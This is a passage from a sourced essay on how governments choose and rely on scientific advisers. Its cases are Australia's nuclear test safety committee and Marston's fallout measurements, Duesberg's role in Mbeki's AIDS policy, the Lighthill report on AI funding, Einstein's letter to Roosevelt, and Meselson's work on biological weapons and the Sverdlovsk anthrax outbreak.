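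The committee could veto a major test, and in September 1956 William Penney, who directed the British tests, cancelled a firing because he expected a veto. But Britain decided what to tell the committee, and the committee decided what to tell ministers. When part of the cloud from a test in June 1956 drifted over the mainland, the acting prime minister, Arthur Fadden, assured the public that there had been no risk. He said the committee's members were "the only persons in a position to judge the matter". He also said that no test had ever gone ahead without the committee's approval, although the first two series had taken place before it existed.

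McClelland, Fitch and Jonas (1985) concluded in *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* that the committee had misled the government about fallout from that test. They called its chairman's advice that conditions were ideal "grossly misleading and irresponsible". The chairman was then Martin, whom Titterton replaced in 1957, so Titterton was not the only source of unjustified reassurance.

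Judging the danger also required knowing who lived downwind, and expertise in nuclear physics didn't help with that. During the 1953 tests, a single patrol officer had to find and warn Aboriginal people scattered over more than 100,000 square kilometres.

### What Marston found in sheep

Hedley Marston was a biochemist who ran a government laboratory for animal nutrition. He agreed to measure how much radioactive iodine from the tests reached the thyroid glands of grazing animals. He started in March 1956, before that year's first explosion, so he knew what normal readings looked like.

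Marston's detector usually registered about 50 counts in 100 seconds. After the first test of 1956, sheep thyroids from two towns gave 800 counts. After the second, some specimens gave between 8,000 and 24,000. But the committee told the prime minister that contamination of the mainland was close to the lowest level anyone could detect. *The Accumulation of Radioactive Iodine in the Thyroids of Grazing Animals* (Marston, 1958) reported some of the highest concentrations in animals 1,500 to 2,000 miles from the explosions.

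British scientists estimated that even 34,000 counts corresponded to only 0.03% of the permissible dose. Marston agreed that the iodine was not a serious hazard. He was more worried about radioactive strontium, which builds up in bone. He argued that if iodine was getting into animals, strontium must be too, though he had not measured any strontium. The Royal Commission later noted that the two elements behave differently in the environment and that iodine had been the greater concern, particularly in milk.

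In a reply to Marston, Titterton and two colleagues objected that there was "no experimental evidence" that such low levels of strontium caused leukaemia or bone cancer. Kehoe had made much the same argument about lead. Radiation experts in the early 1950s also believed in safe thresholds for most effects, but by 1965 the international body that set the standards assumed that any dose might carry some risk.

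Marston published all his iodine measurements, although people have sometimes claimed that the authorities suppressed his results. The Australian committee and the British weapons laboratory made him remove two graphs that could have revealed details of the bomb's design. Penney, who was in charge of the British tests, wrote that he did not want to stop Marston from commenting on health and safety. The committee, which was supposed to protect the public, was more hostile to Marston's criticism than Penney was.

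### Would another adviser have stopped the tests?

Menzies wanted to help Britain and had agreed to the first bomb test before Titterton could have had much influence. Martin gave assurances similar to Titterton's. On the first two parts of the influence test, Titterton's role does not explain why Australia accepted the bombs.

Titterton had more influence over the smaller experiments that continued until 1963. Some used conventional explosives to blow up bomb parts containing plutonium, and one series, Vixen B, used about 22 kilograms of plutonium. McClelland and colleagues concluded that Titterton had recommended the 1959 experiments without consulting his own committee. They found that he was willing to hide information from the government if he thought this would help Britain, and called him "from first to last, 'their man'".

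Defence officials started asking questions about Vixen B in 1960, and more departments joined in approving experiments. Ministers received more information as Titterton's role shrank, which is fairly good evidence that he had been withholding it, though the British were also under pressure to disclose more. The experiments continued anyway. A different adviser would probably have changed what ministers knew and might have delayed some firings, but Australia would still have hosted the tests.

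A more independent committee could still have made the tests safer. In 1956 the British fired one bomb even though forecasts showed that the fallout would exceed limits the committee had proposed. The commission thought that fallout from the tests had probably caused some cancers in Australia, but could not say how many.

Roff (2023) questions the report's verdict on Titterton, asking whether it was fair to say that Britain had planted him on Menzies. *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*, a newspaper article from the time, notes that French tests in the Pacific dropped more fallout on Australia than all twelve British tests.

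### The outsiders

Neither Patterson nor Marston specialised in how pollutants affect people. Both were more reliable when reporting their measurements than when discussing human health. Marston guessed wrong about strontium, and although Patterson guessed right about lead, he could not have proved it in 1965.

Staying in their own field would keep experts from making mistakes like Marston's, but it would also have kept Patterson, a geochemist, from studying lead poisoning. He would have cleaned his samples, dated the Earth and left the subject to its leading specialist, Robert Kehoe.

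## When the government picks the expert: Duesberg in South Africa and Lighthill in Britain

Robert Menzies asked Britain for a statement that its bomb tests were harmless and received one within five days. A leader who wants support for a less popular view may have to search longer but will probably find it.

Suppose that 2% of the qualified scientists in a field reject what the rest believe. A minister who consults ten scientists from the field at random has about an 18% chance of meeting a dissenter, and one who consults two hundred has a 98% chance. In practice, a minister can go straight to the dissenters, because they write books and give interviews.

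If a government chose a scientist for agreeing with it, that agreement is very weak evidence that the government is right. But the scientist's qualifications are still real, and the minister can cite them whenever anyone objects. It helps to know how any celebrated adviser got the job, including France's advisers on AI.

### Mbeki finds a virologist

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999 and soon began to question whether HIV causes AIDS. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the most distinguished scientist who denied that it does. He was an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1970 he and Peter Vogt had reported that a virus that causes cancer in birds carried genetic material that similar but harmless viruses lacked, which was important early work on the genes involved in cancer.

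Duesberg believed that HIV was harmless and blamed AIDS on recreational drugs, malnutrition and the medicines doctors gave to people with HIV, especially AZT. AZT does have serious side effects, particularly at the high doses doctors first used, so part of what he said was true.

Duesberg was a retrovirus expert talking about a retrovirus, unlike Linus Pauling, who was far outside chemistry when he recommended vitamin C for cancer. A president who asked only whether Duesberg knew the subject would therefore have been reassured. But what makes people ill is one of Ballantyne's hybridized questions, and answering it also takes knowledge of how diseases spread and what drugs do to patients. Other retrovirus experts had looked at the same evidence and overwhelmingly disagreed with him.

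In April 2000 Mbeki wrote to other world leaders to defend his decision to consult the dissenters. He compared the pressure to ignore them to the way the apartheid government had silenced its opponents. He was right that a majority can be wrong. Most specialists on lead had accepted Robert Kehoe's view for decades before Clair Patterson challenged it. It is reasonable for a president to read a dissenter's work and ask other specialists to answer it.

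That year Mbeki set up an advisory panel on AIDS. It included mainstream researchers and several people, Duesberg among them, who denied that HIV was the cause. The deniers made up a far larger share of the panel than of the field. The panel could not agree, and a government that wanted to delay treatment could now say that experts were divided.

The dissenters also disagreed with one another. Duesberg thought that HIV existed but was harmless. The Perth Group, an Australian group whose work also influenced Mbeki, claimed that nobody had proved the virus existed. Anyone trying to find out what causes AIDS would have to choose between these theories, but both could be used as reasons to distrust AIDS drugs. Boswell counts this kind of indifference to detail among the signs of the substantiating use of expertise.

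More than 5,000 scientists and doctors replied in the Durban Declaration, which *Nature* published in July 2000 to coincide with an international AIDS conference in the city. They called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". Every signatory needed a doctorate or a medical degree, and the organisers asked employees of commercial companies not to sign, to prevent claims that the drug industry had bought the result. Although organisers of a declaration choose whom to approach, and signatures do not make a claim true, 5,000 of them made it hard to maintain that the experts were evenly split.

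### The court and the clinics

The government's doubts affected mothers and babies first. A pregnant woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child, and a short course of the drug nevirapine makes this much less likely. The manufacturer had offered the drug free, but the government restricted it to a few test sites. It said it was worried about safety, drug resistance, and whether ordinary clinics could counsel the mothers properly.

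The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that included many people with HIV, took the government to court. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to remove the restrictions and let public hospitals give nevirapine when a doctor thought it necessary. The judges had to decide only whether it was reasonable to keep a donated drug from patients whose hospitals could already provide it, which was much easier than deciding whether Duesberg was right.

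The cabinet approved a national treatment plan in 2003, and public clinics began offering antiretroviral drugs the next year. Progress was slow until Mbeki and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, left office in 2008.

Mass treatment also tested Duesberg's claim that the drugs caused AIDS. By 2014, treatment had cut South Africa's adult deaths from HIV by about three quarters compared with no treatment, according to the model in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*. If the drugs caused AIDS, giving them to millions of people should have produced many more deaths.

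### How many people died

In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues published an estimate of what the delay had cost. As *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* describes it, they compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number that South Africa could reasonably have treated. The calculation has this form:

years of life lost = (people the country could have treated − people it did treat) × years gained per person

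"Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa" concluded that more than 330,000 people died because there was no timely treatment programme. They lost about 2.2 million years of life, or between six and seven years each. The paper also concluded that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine, and that these babies lost 1.6 million years of life, or about 46 years each. The total loss was 3.8 million years.

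The least certain part of the estimate is the number of people the country could have treated, because nobody can observe it. The result is also quite sensitive to this number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country treated 170,000 people and could have treated 500,000, a loss of 330,000. If it could have treated only 400,000, the loss falls to 230,000, so lowering the guess by 20% lowers the result by 30%. The estimate also relies on an average benefit per patient, although some patients start treatment too late or stop taking the pills.

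The later model provides a rough check on the figure of 330,000. It estimates that the treatment South Africa provided prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a swift programme with high uptake would have prevented 2.20 million. The difference is 480,000 deaths and 2.65 million years of life. This comparison neither confirms nor refutes the earlier figure, because it covers a longer period, including six years after Mbeki had gone, and measures the country against a best case. But it suggests that the delay caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

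### Duesberg's share

Both estimates measure the effect of the government's policy, and neither divides the blame between Mbeki and the scientists he listened to.

Mbeki already distrusted the medical establishment. As deputy president in the late 1990s, he had defended Virodene, a supposed AIDS drug whose main ingredient was an industrial solvent. Its promoters had given it to eleven patients without approval. This suggests that he would have quarrelled with the experts even without Duesberg. But Virodene was supposed to treat HIV, and Mbeki would have had little reason to defend it if he already thought the virus was harmless. The dissenters therefore probably changed what he believed, as well as giving him arguments for it.

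Duesberg was only one of several AIDS dissidents. If he had refused to join the panel, Mbeki could still have consulted others, such as the Perth Group, but they would have been less impressive because none of them had Duesberg's record in retrovirus research.

The last part of the influence test also suggests that Duesberg's role was limited. Duesberg, who died in January 2026, never changed his mind. Policy changed anyway while Mbeki was still president, first when the court intervened and then when the cabinet approved treatment.

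Mbeki and his minister bear most of the responsibility, because they had the power to provide the drugs and thousands of scientists had told them that Duesberg was wrong. Nobody can calculate Duesberg's share, but even a small share of so many deaths would be large. If there was only a one-in-twenty chance that Mbeki would have agreed to provide the drugs at the start without Duesberg's influence, Duesberg's expected contribution would be about 16,500 deaths.

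### Britain asks an outsider about AI

In the early 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers were asking Britain's Science Research Council for more and more money, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent opinion. He asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had founded the modern study of the noise that moving air makes, including the noise of jet engines.

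Flowers picked Lighthill partly because he did not work on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) described how the field looked to "a lay person" after two months of reading and talking to researchers, and he called the result a "highly personal view". Agar (2020) reports in *What is science for?* that Lighthill's expenses claim was for thirty-nine days' work at £12.60 a day.

Appointing an outsider guards against conflicts of interest, which was also a reason to keep radiologists off Canada's breast screening panel, but it does not guard against strong opinions. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that he would see little value in a robot that stacked toy blocks.

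The council may not have wanted a completely open verdict, since Agar also shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, connects this steer with the high cost of the American computers that the main AI groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted. Howe (2007), who worked at Edinburgh at the time, gives another reason for the review in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. He says the council had heard how badly the senior AI researchers there were getting on.

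### Three categories and an explosion

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

| Category | What it included | What he thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Machines for particular jobs, such as reading print or assembling products | Some respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped |
| B: building robots, or the "bridge" | Machines and programs that imitate people at games, puzzles or stacking blocks, and might help both A and C | A failure, with no clear reason to continue |
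| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | Models of the brain and mind to compare with experiments | Some respectable results, mainly in psychology |

He expected A to do well over the next twenty-five years by moving closer to engineering, and C by moving closer to biology. He thought B would wither, and that AI would then stop being a single field.

His most general argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a program has to find which of its stored facts, taken together, solve a problem. With 20 facts there are about a million possible groups, and a computer that checks a million groups a second needs about one second. With 50 facts it needs about 36 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

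Researchers got round this with *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for which possibilities the program could ignore. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he credited human intelligence because people had to supply them. A chess program, for example, judged positions with a formula that contained the knowledge of human players, and the computer contributed mostly speed. Even then, the best programs played only as well as a decent club player. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

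This was a feasibility argument, like Bush's about rockets and Smalley's about fingers, and it had a similar weakness. The explosion rules out a program that checks everything, but not one that learns what to ignore. Lighthill knew about learning programs, but they were not much use for chess in 1972. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

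In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy complained that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. His bigger objection was that Lighthill's categories left out what he saw as the field's main work, the study of problem solving itself, whether by people, animals or machines. Someone who divided the study of flight into airliners and birds might similarly treat the theory of wings as a bridge between the two and judge it by its recent contributions to each.

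Lighthill seems to have got the categories from Donald Michie, one of the people he was criticising. Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, had drawn the field in the 1960s as a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. Agar thinks the two maps are too similar to be a coincidence.

Lighthill also strayed further from mathematics than he needed to. He suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he added that he might be quite wrong.

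### The argument on television

The council published the survey in April 1973 together with replies. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes both agreement and disagreement with Lighthill from AI researchers and from scientists in other fields. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had helped to found the Edinburgh department and thought AI was mainly useful for understanding the mind. Michie defended robots and asked for more money. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, also defended the research in category B, and suggested that the B should stand for "basic".

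The BBC then filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents: Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence, a subject close to Lighthill's own, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy had no answer ready, but he was sorry that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how easily Lighthill gave up on a science.

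McCarthy himself judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", and he criticised colleagues who published overconfident predictions. He had bet £250 that a chess program would do much better by 1978, and he lost.

### Did the report cause the cuts?

British AI research shrank quickly. Michie (1990), commenting on the article *Lighthill 17 years on*, says his robot project ended in February 1973, after the survey had circulated in Whitehall but two months before it was published. He says many of the best young researchers went abroad because there was no money for them at home. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academics, according to Williams (2024).

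Lighthill did not act alone. The council was already worried about the cost of computers and the quarrels at Edinburgh, and Flowers gave him some direction before he started. Agar cites the historian James Fleck, who found that other university departments resented AI researchers for getting so much publicity and doing so little teaching. Confidence in AI also fell in the United States, though by less, so British researchers would probably have had a difficult decade anyway.

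In June 1972, however, the council's own computing committee had published a review that singled out machine intelligence for more support. Michie says that the full council had endorsed this review and never formally considered Lighthill's. If so, the official policy was to expand AI, and Lighthill's private report to the chairman helped to overturn it. Michie was hardly impartial, since he had lost his robot, but the committee's recommendation is on record.

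*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), the article Michie was answering, helps explain how a personal view could have this effect. As a civil servant, Lam had sat on a government research board and been called for jury service in the same period, and he found that the two groups behaved alike. Their members were sensible people who did not know what to think and were grateful to anyone who offered a firm opinion. Lam thought Lighthill's survey had swayed the scientific establishment in the same way, and that it had most effect on the great majority who never read it. Those people heard that Lighthill was against AI, but they would not have heard that he described himself as a lay person or that he had praised two of his three categories.

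The report was probably the main reason the cuts fell so heavily on general AI and robots, and it may have made them considerably deeper, but it was not the only reason for them. Lighthill's influence is especially hard to separate from that of Flowers, because Flowers, as chairman, had hinted at the answer he expected, and the report partly reflected his own view.

### The money comes back

Government funding for AI returned even though Lighthill did not change his mind. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme for advanced computing, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. By then companies were using expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. Lam thinks the main cause of the revival was Japan's announcement of a large project to build a new generation of intelligent computers. That project drew heavily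 on a version of the programming language Prolog that David Warren had designed at Edinburgh while funding was scarce.

Needham had changed his mind by then. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly improving Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The next month Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by sidelining Michie. That claim is hard to reconcile with a department of four people.

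Lighthill's influence also survived in the terms officials used. Michie says the officials who ran Alvey carefully avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and paid for "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. Planning and logic programming fitted under this label, but machine learning, the basis of most of today's AI, did not fit easily.

Some of Lighthill's forecasts were good. He said that researchers did not expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge to appear in the twentieth century, and none did. Lam judged in 1990 that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. Lighthill was too pessimistic about machine translation, which the European Commission was already using by 1990, although its system once mistook the "channel" in "satellite channel" for the English Channel when translating into French. He also called handwriting recognition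 "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques before the century ended.

### Promise and danger

The council had asked Lighthill whether AI research deserved money, so his report judged the field's promise. Nobody had asked him whether the research might do harm. He therefore did not dismiss a danger, as Cherwell did with the rocket, and it would be unfair to blame him for failing to foresee today's arguments about catastrophe.

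But officials can easily reuse a feasibility argument like Lighthill's to dismiss a danger. Some scientists who wrote to him expected machines to be more intelligent than people by 2000, and he treated this as an example of wild prediction. He consulted the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An official who accepted Lighthill's view in 1973 had no reason to worry about whether such a machine would be docile.

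Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, and said that nobody should base research decisions on such guesses. His forecast therefore covered a limited period, unlike Smalley's prediction that there would never be a self-replicating nanobot. An official who remembered only that a famous mathematician had found little in AI would not have known when to reconsider the question.

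## Warnings that rested on one name: Einstein and Meselson

A famous scientist's name can add weight to a warning as well as to a dismissal. In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later patented it, but few people outside physics had heard of him. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, he and two other Hungarian refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to give the warning instead. Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world, and GHDI's *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* says he knew Roosevelt personally.

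### The letter to Roosevelt

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. If the number of splits doubles with each round, eighty doublings will split roughly a kilogram of uranium. Einstein had not worked on chain reactions, and when Szilard explained the idea to him that July, Einstein said the possibility had never occurred to him.

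Szilard drafted the letter, and Einstein signed it with the date 2 August 1939. In the text, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprinted, Einstein begins by naming Enrico Fermi and Szilard, whose work he had seen in manuscript. Their work led him to expect that uranium would soon become an important source of energy. He thought bombs were conceivable but "much less certain". He wrote that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over.

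Einstein was careful here in speaking outside his own research. He had consulted the specialists, as Ballantyne would recommend, and he told Roosevelt who they were. His evidence about German intentions was much weaker, because a country preparing for war might stop exporting a metal for many reasons. But his suspicion was correct, since Germany had started a nuclear programme that April.

The outbreak of war delayed the letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took it to him on 11 October, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Roosevelt set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant, for experiments, was about $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, eventually cost nearly $2 billion.

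### Why the British report mattered more

The Manhattan Project did not begin until 1942, though people often credit the letter with launching it. The letter gave Roosevelt no estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Szilard and Einstein were thinking of a large mass of ordinary uranium, so they imagined a boat carrying the bomb.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, argued that a small sphere of pure uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, would be enough for a bomb. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

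Historians give this report more credit for the American decision because officials could use its estimates to plan a project, and because policy changed soon after they read it. On 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost.

The committee that Roosevelt created in response to Einstein nearly became an obstacle. Briggs had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, the physicist whom Australia later left off its nuclear safety committee, discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941. He then urged one American physicist after another to take the bomb seriously.

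Einstein's name persuaded a government that had shown little interest to form a committee. But the large change came two years later, and he had no part in it. The Army had refused him a security clearance in 1940. Frisch and Peierls had not needed his letter, so Britain would probably have reached the same conclusion without it. The letter may still have saved time, because the early grants paid for reactor experiments that the Manhattan Project later built on.

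### A biologist at the arms control agency

Thirty years later, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson helped persuade another president to give up a weapon. Meselson was known for an experiment with Franklin Stahl that showed how DNA copies itself. Interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled spending the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he told his boss that he knew nothing about them and, as a chemist and biologist, would rather look at chemical and biological weapons.

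At Fort Detrick, the Army's germ warfare laboratory in Maryland, a colonel showed Meselson a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the Army made anthrax spores. Meselson asked why it made them, and the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from introducing a cheap way to destroy a city.

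Meselson explained the military side of the argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969, in testimony that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He said it would be "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power with germs, because days would pass before anyone fell ill and the victims' missiles would still work. Small or poor countries without nuclear weapons, he argued, had more reason to want germ weapons. That September, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), he concluded that America's main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them.

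Meselson also told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. He may have been too sceptical. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that secret American field trials had demonstrated that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. But his main argument, that the United States did not need germ weapons if they failed and had even more reason to discourage everyone else from having them if they worked, did not depend on the answer.

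The weaker part of Meselson's argument was the assumption that other countries would follow America's example. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly went on developing them.

### From the lunch room to the White House

Meselson and Henry Kissinger had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard. After Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and later said that it had made a big impression.

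Meselson remembers Kissinger as a good friend by then. But in November 1969, when the New York Times called them close friends and neighbours, he wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if it were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived. He may have been trying to spare Kissinger embarrassment, or he may now remember the friendship as closer than it was.

On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Meselson phoned Kissinger that evening to ask whether his paper had been useful. A White House note of the call, filed with a letter from Slater (1969), records that Kissinger said it had. Kissinger said the paper was good because it showed people inside and outside the government working together, and that they had done this quietly, which made it hard for opponents to organise. He did not say that the paper had changed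 anyone's mind.

Many other people wanted the same thing. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review of the weapons programmes. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July. Congress and the press had been asking questions since 1968, when nerve gas from an Army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah. At the last National Security Council meeting before the announcement, only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping the germ weapons programme. Nixon told the meeting that public relations were very important. He was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

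On the influence test, then, Meselson was probably not decisive. But the test works only if the other advice was independent of his, and some of it was not. Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, told Kissinger in August that 29 experts and officials had met to discuss biological weapons and thought the weapons would add nothing to the nuclear deterrent. Meselson had co-chaired that meeting. He also contributed to a report by the president's science advisers that reached a similar conclusion. He had been making the argument for six years, so some of the others who made it had probably taken it from him.

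The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for a smaller decision, in February 1970, about toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using them. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended renouncing toxins from living organisms but allowing the same substances if chemists made them. The State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Meselson had argued for the same in a paper he sent Kissinger. Nixon rejected Kissinger's advice and renounced them all.

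According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only one section of the paper had mattered to Nixon. In that section, on the president's credibility, Meselson borrowed a question from a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson normally left politics out of his papers. If the story is true, a distinguished biologist changed the policy with an argument that required no biology. But the story depends on Meselson's memory of a conversation, and in the same interview he mistakenly describes Ronald Reagan as making missile defence policy in 1969.

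Meselson told Rezek, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that scientists' influence depends greatly on their relations with particular presidents and senior officials. An equally good argument from a scientist without such connections might never have reached Nixon.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, but American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. According to the National Security Archive, intelligence analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepts from that spring. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

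Meselson was more inclined to believe the Soviet account. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 anthrax cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. He and three colleagues thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence. Livestock in the region had caught anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, so the story was possible. Meselson also had a reason to prefer it, because an accident at a weapons laboratory would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty he had worked for.

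The Soviet government had an evidence monopoly, and Meselson kept asking it to let independent scientists visit. After the Soviet Union collapsed he finally took a team to the city, in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team included a sociologist, a veterinary expert and a Russian doctor who had treated the victims. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, explain how they managed without them:

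1. They started with a list of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government had compensated, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies. After corrections they had 66 deaths, and they also identified 11 survivors.
2. They interviewed families to find out where the patients had lived and worked. They had both places for 66 patients, some of them survivors, and mapped where each had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
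3. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the zone. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient fell ill on 4 April.
4. Between those dates, airport records showed the wind blowing along the zone only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it blew that way in fewer than 2% of reports.
5. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

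Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The Russian pathologists' autopsy evidence also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

Some people objected that an accident at Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to it than farther away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud gets wider as it drifts. They calculated that the dose at the centre fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source. But the cloud also became about ten times wider, so the total dose across it fell only by a factor of four.

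"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Meselson had doubted in 1969 that anyone could make an anthrax weapon work, but this tiny accidental release killed at least 66 people.

Meselson's team could not say what had gone wrong inside the compound. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* later blamed missing air filters and put the deaths at 68 or more. A Russian newspaper had already quoted President Boris Yeltsin blaming the military in May 1992, although another Russian official then cast doubt on the claim. The team added evidence that other scientists could check, and Meselson called it "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

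In the article, Meselson and his colleagues acknowledged that they had earlier found the Soviet case plausible. Peter Duesberg and Robert Kehoe never made a similar admission about their own mistakes. Meselson could change his mind without looking foolish partly because he had asked for more evidence in 1988 instead of declaring the matter settled.

Anyone could examine Meselson's 1969 argument against American germ weapons without secret data, but his 1988 view of Sverdlovsk relied on doctors whose records he could not see. He was just as intelligent in 1988 and still knew anthrax well, but having been right about American germ weapons was a poor reason to trust him about Sverdlovsk.

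### When a false warning is costly

Whether it is sensible to require less evidence for a warning than for a dismissal depends on what the scientist giving the warning wants the government to do. A lower standard can seem reasonable because leaving people exposed to a real danger is worse than wasting effort on a false one.

Suppose that fires from the refrigerator coolant would cost £1 billion if the danger is real, and that the government can prevent them completely by acting. Acting makes sense if:

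probability of the danger × cost of the harm > cost of acting

A ban that costs industry £200 million is worth it only if the chance that the danger is real is above 20%. If £1 million of tests would show in time whether it is real, finding a real danger would save £800 million after the cost of the ban, so the tests are worth paying for even if the chance is only one in five hundred. The minister could therefore order tests on the word of a single chemist but should want much better evidence before banning anything. Roosevelt similarly spent $6,000 because of Einstein's letter but waited for better estimates before spending billions. By the same reasoning, warnings about AI from researchers as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could justify paying for research before they could justify a ban.

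The formula is easy to abuse because it can justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. Officials can guard against this by asking how the harm would happen and whether a cheap experiment could test it. Szilard and Fermi had good answers to both questions.

A false warning can also kill people. Duesberg dismissed the danger of HIV but also warned that AIDS drugs were poisonous, and this warning helped keep medicine from patients who needed it. A rule that favoured warnings over dismissals would not have helped Thabo Mbeki, because Duesberg gave him both.

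The response to a warning can create its own danger. Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, but the United States built several and dropped two on Japan. Einstein later called his letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). The letter was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could know that the Germans would fail. But any warning that a rival may be ahead, including John von Neumann's about Soviet missiles, can push a country to race a rival that is not ahead.

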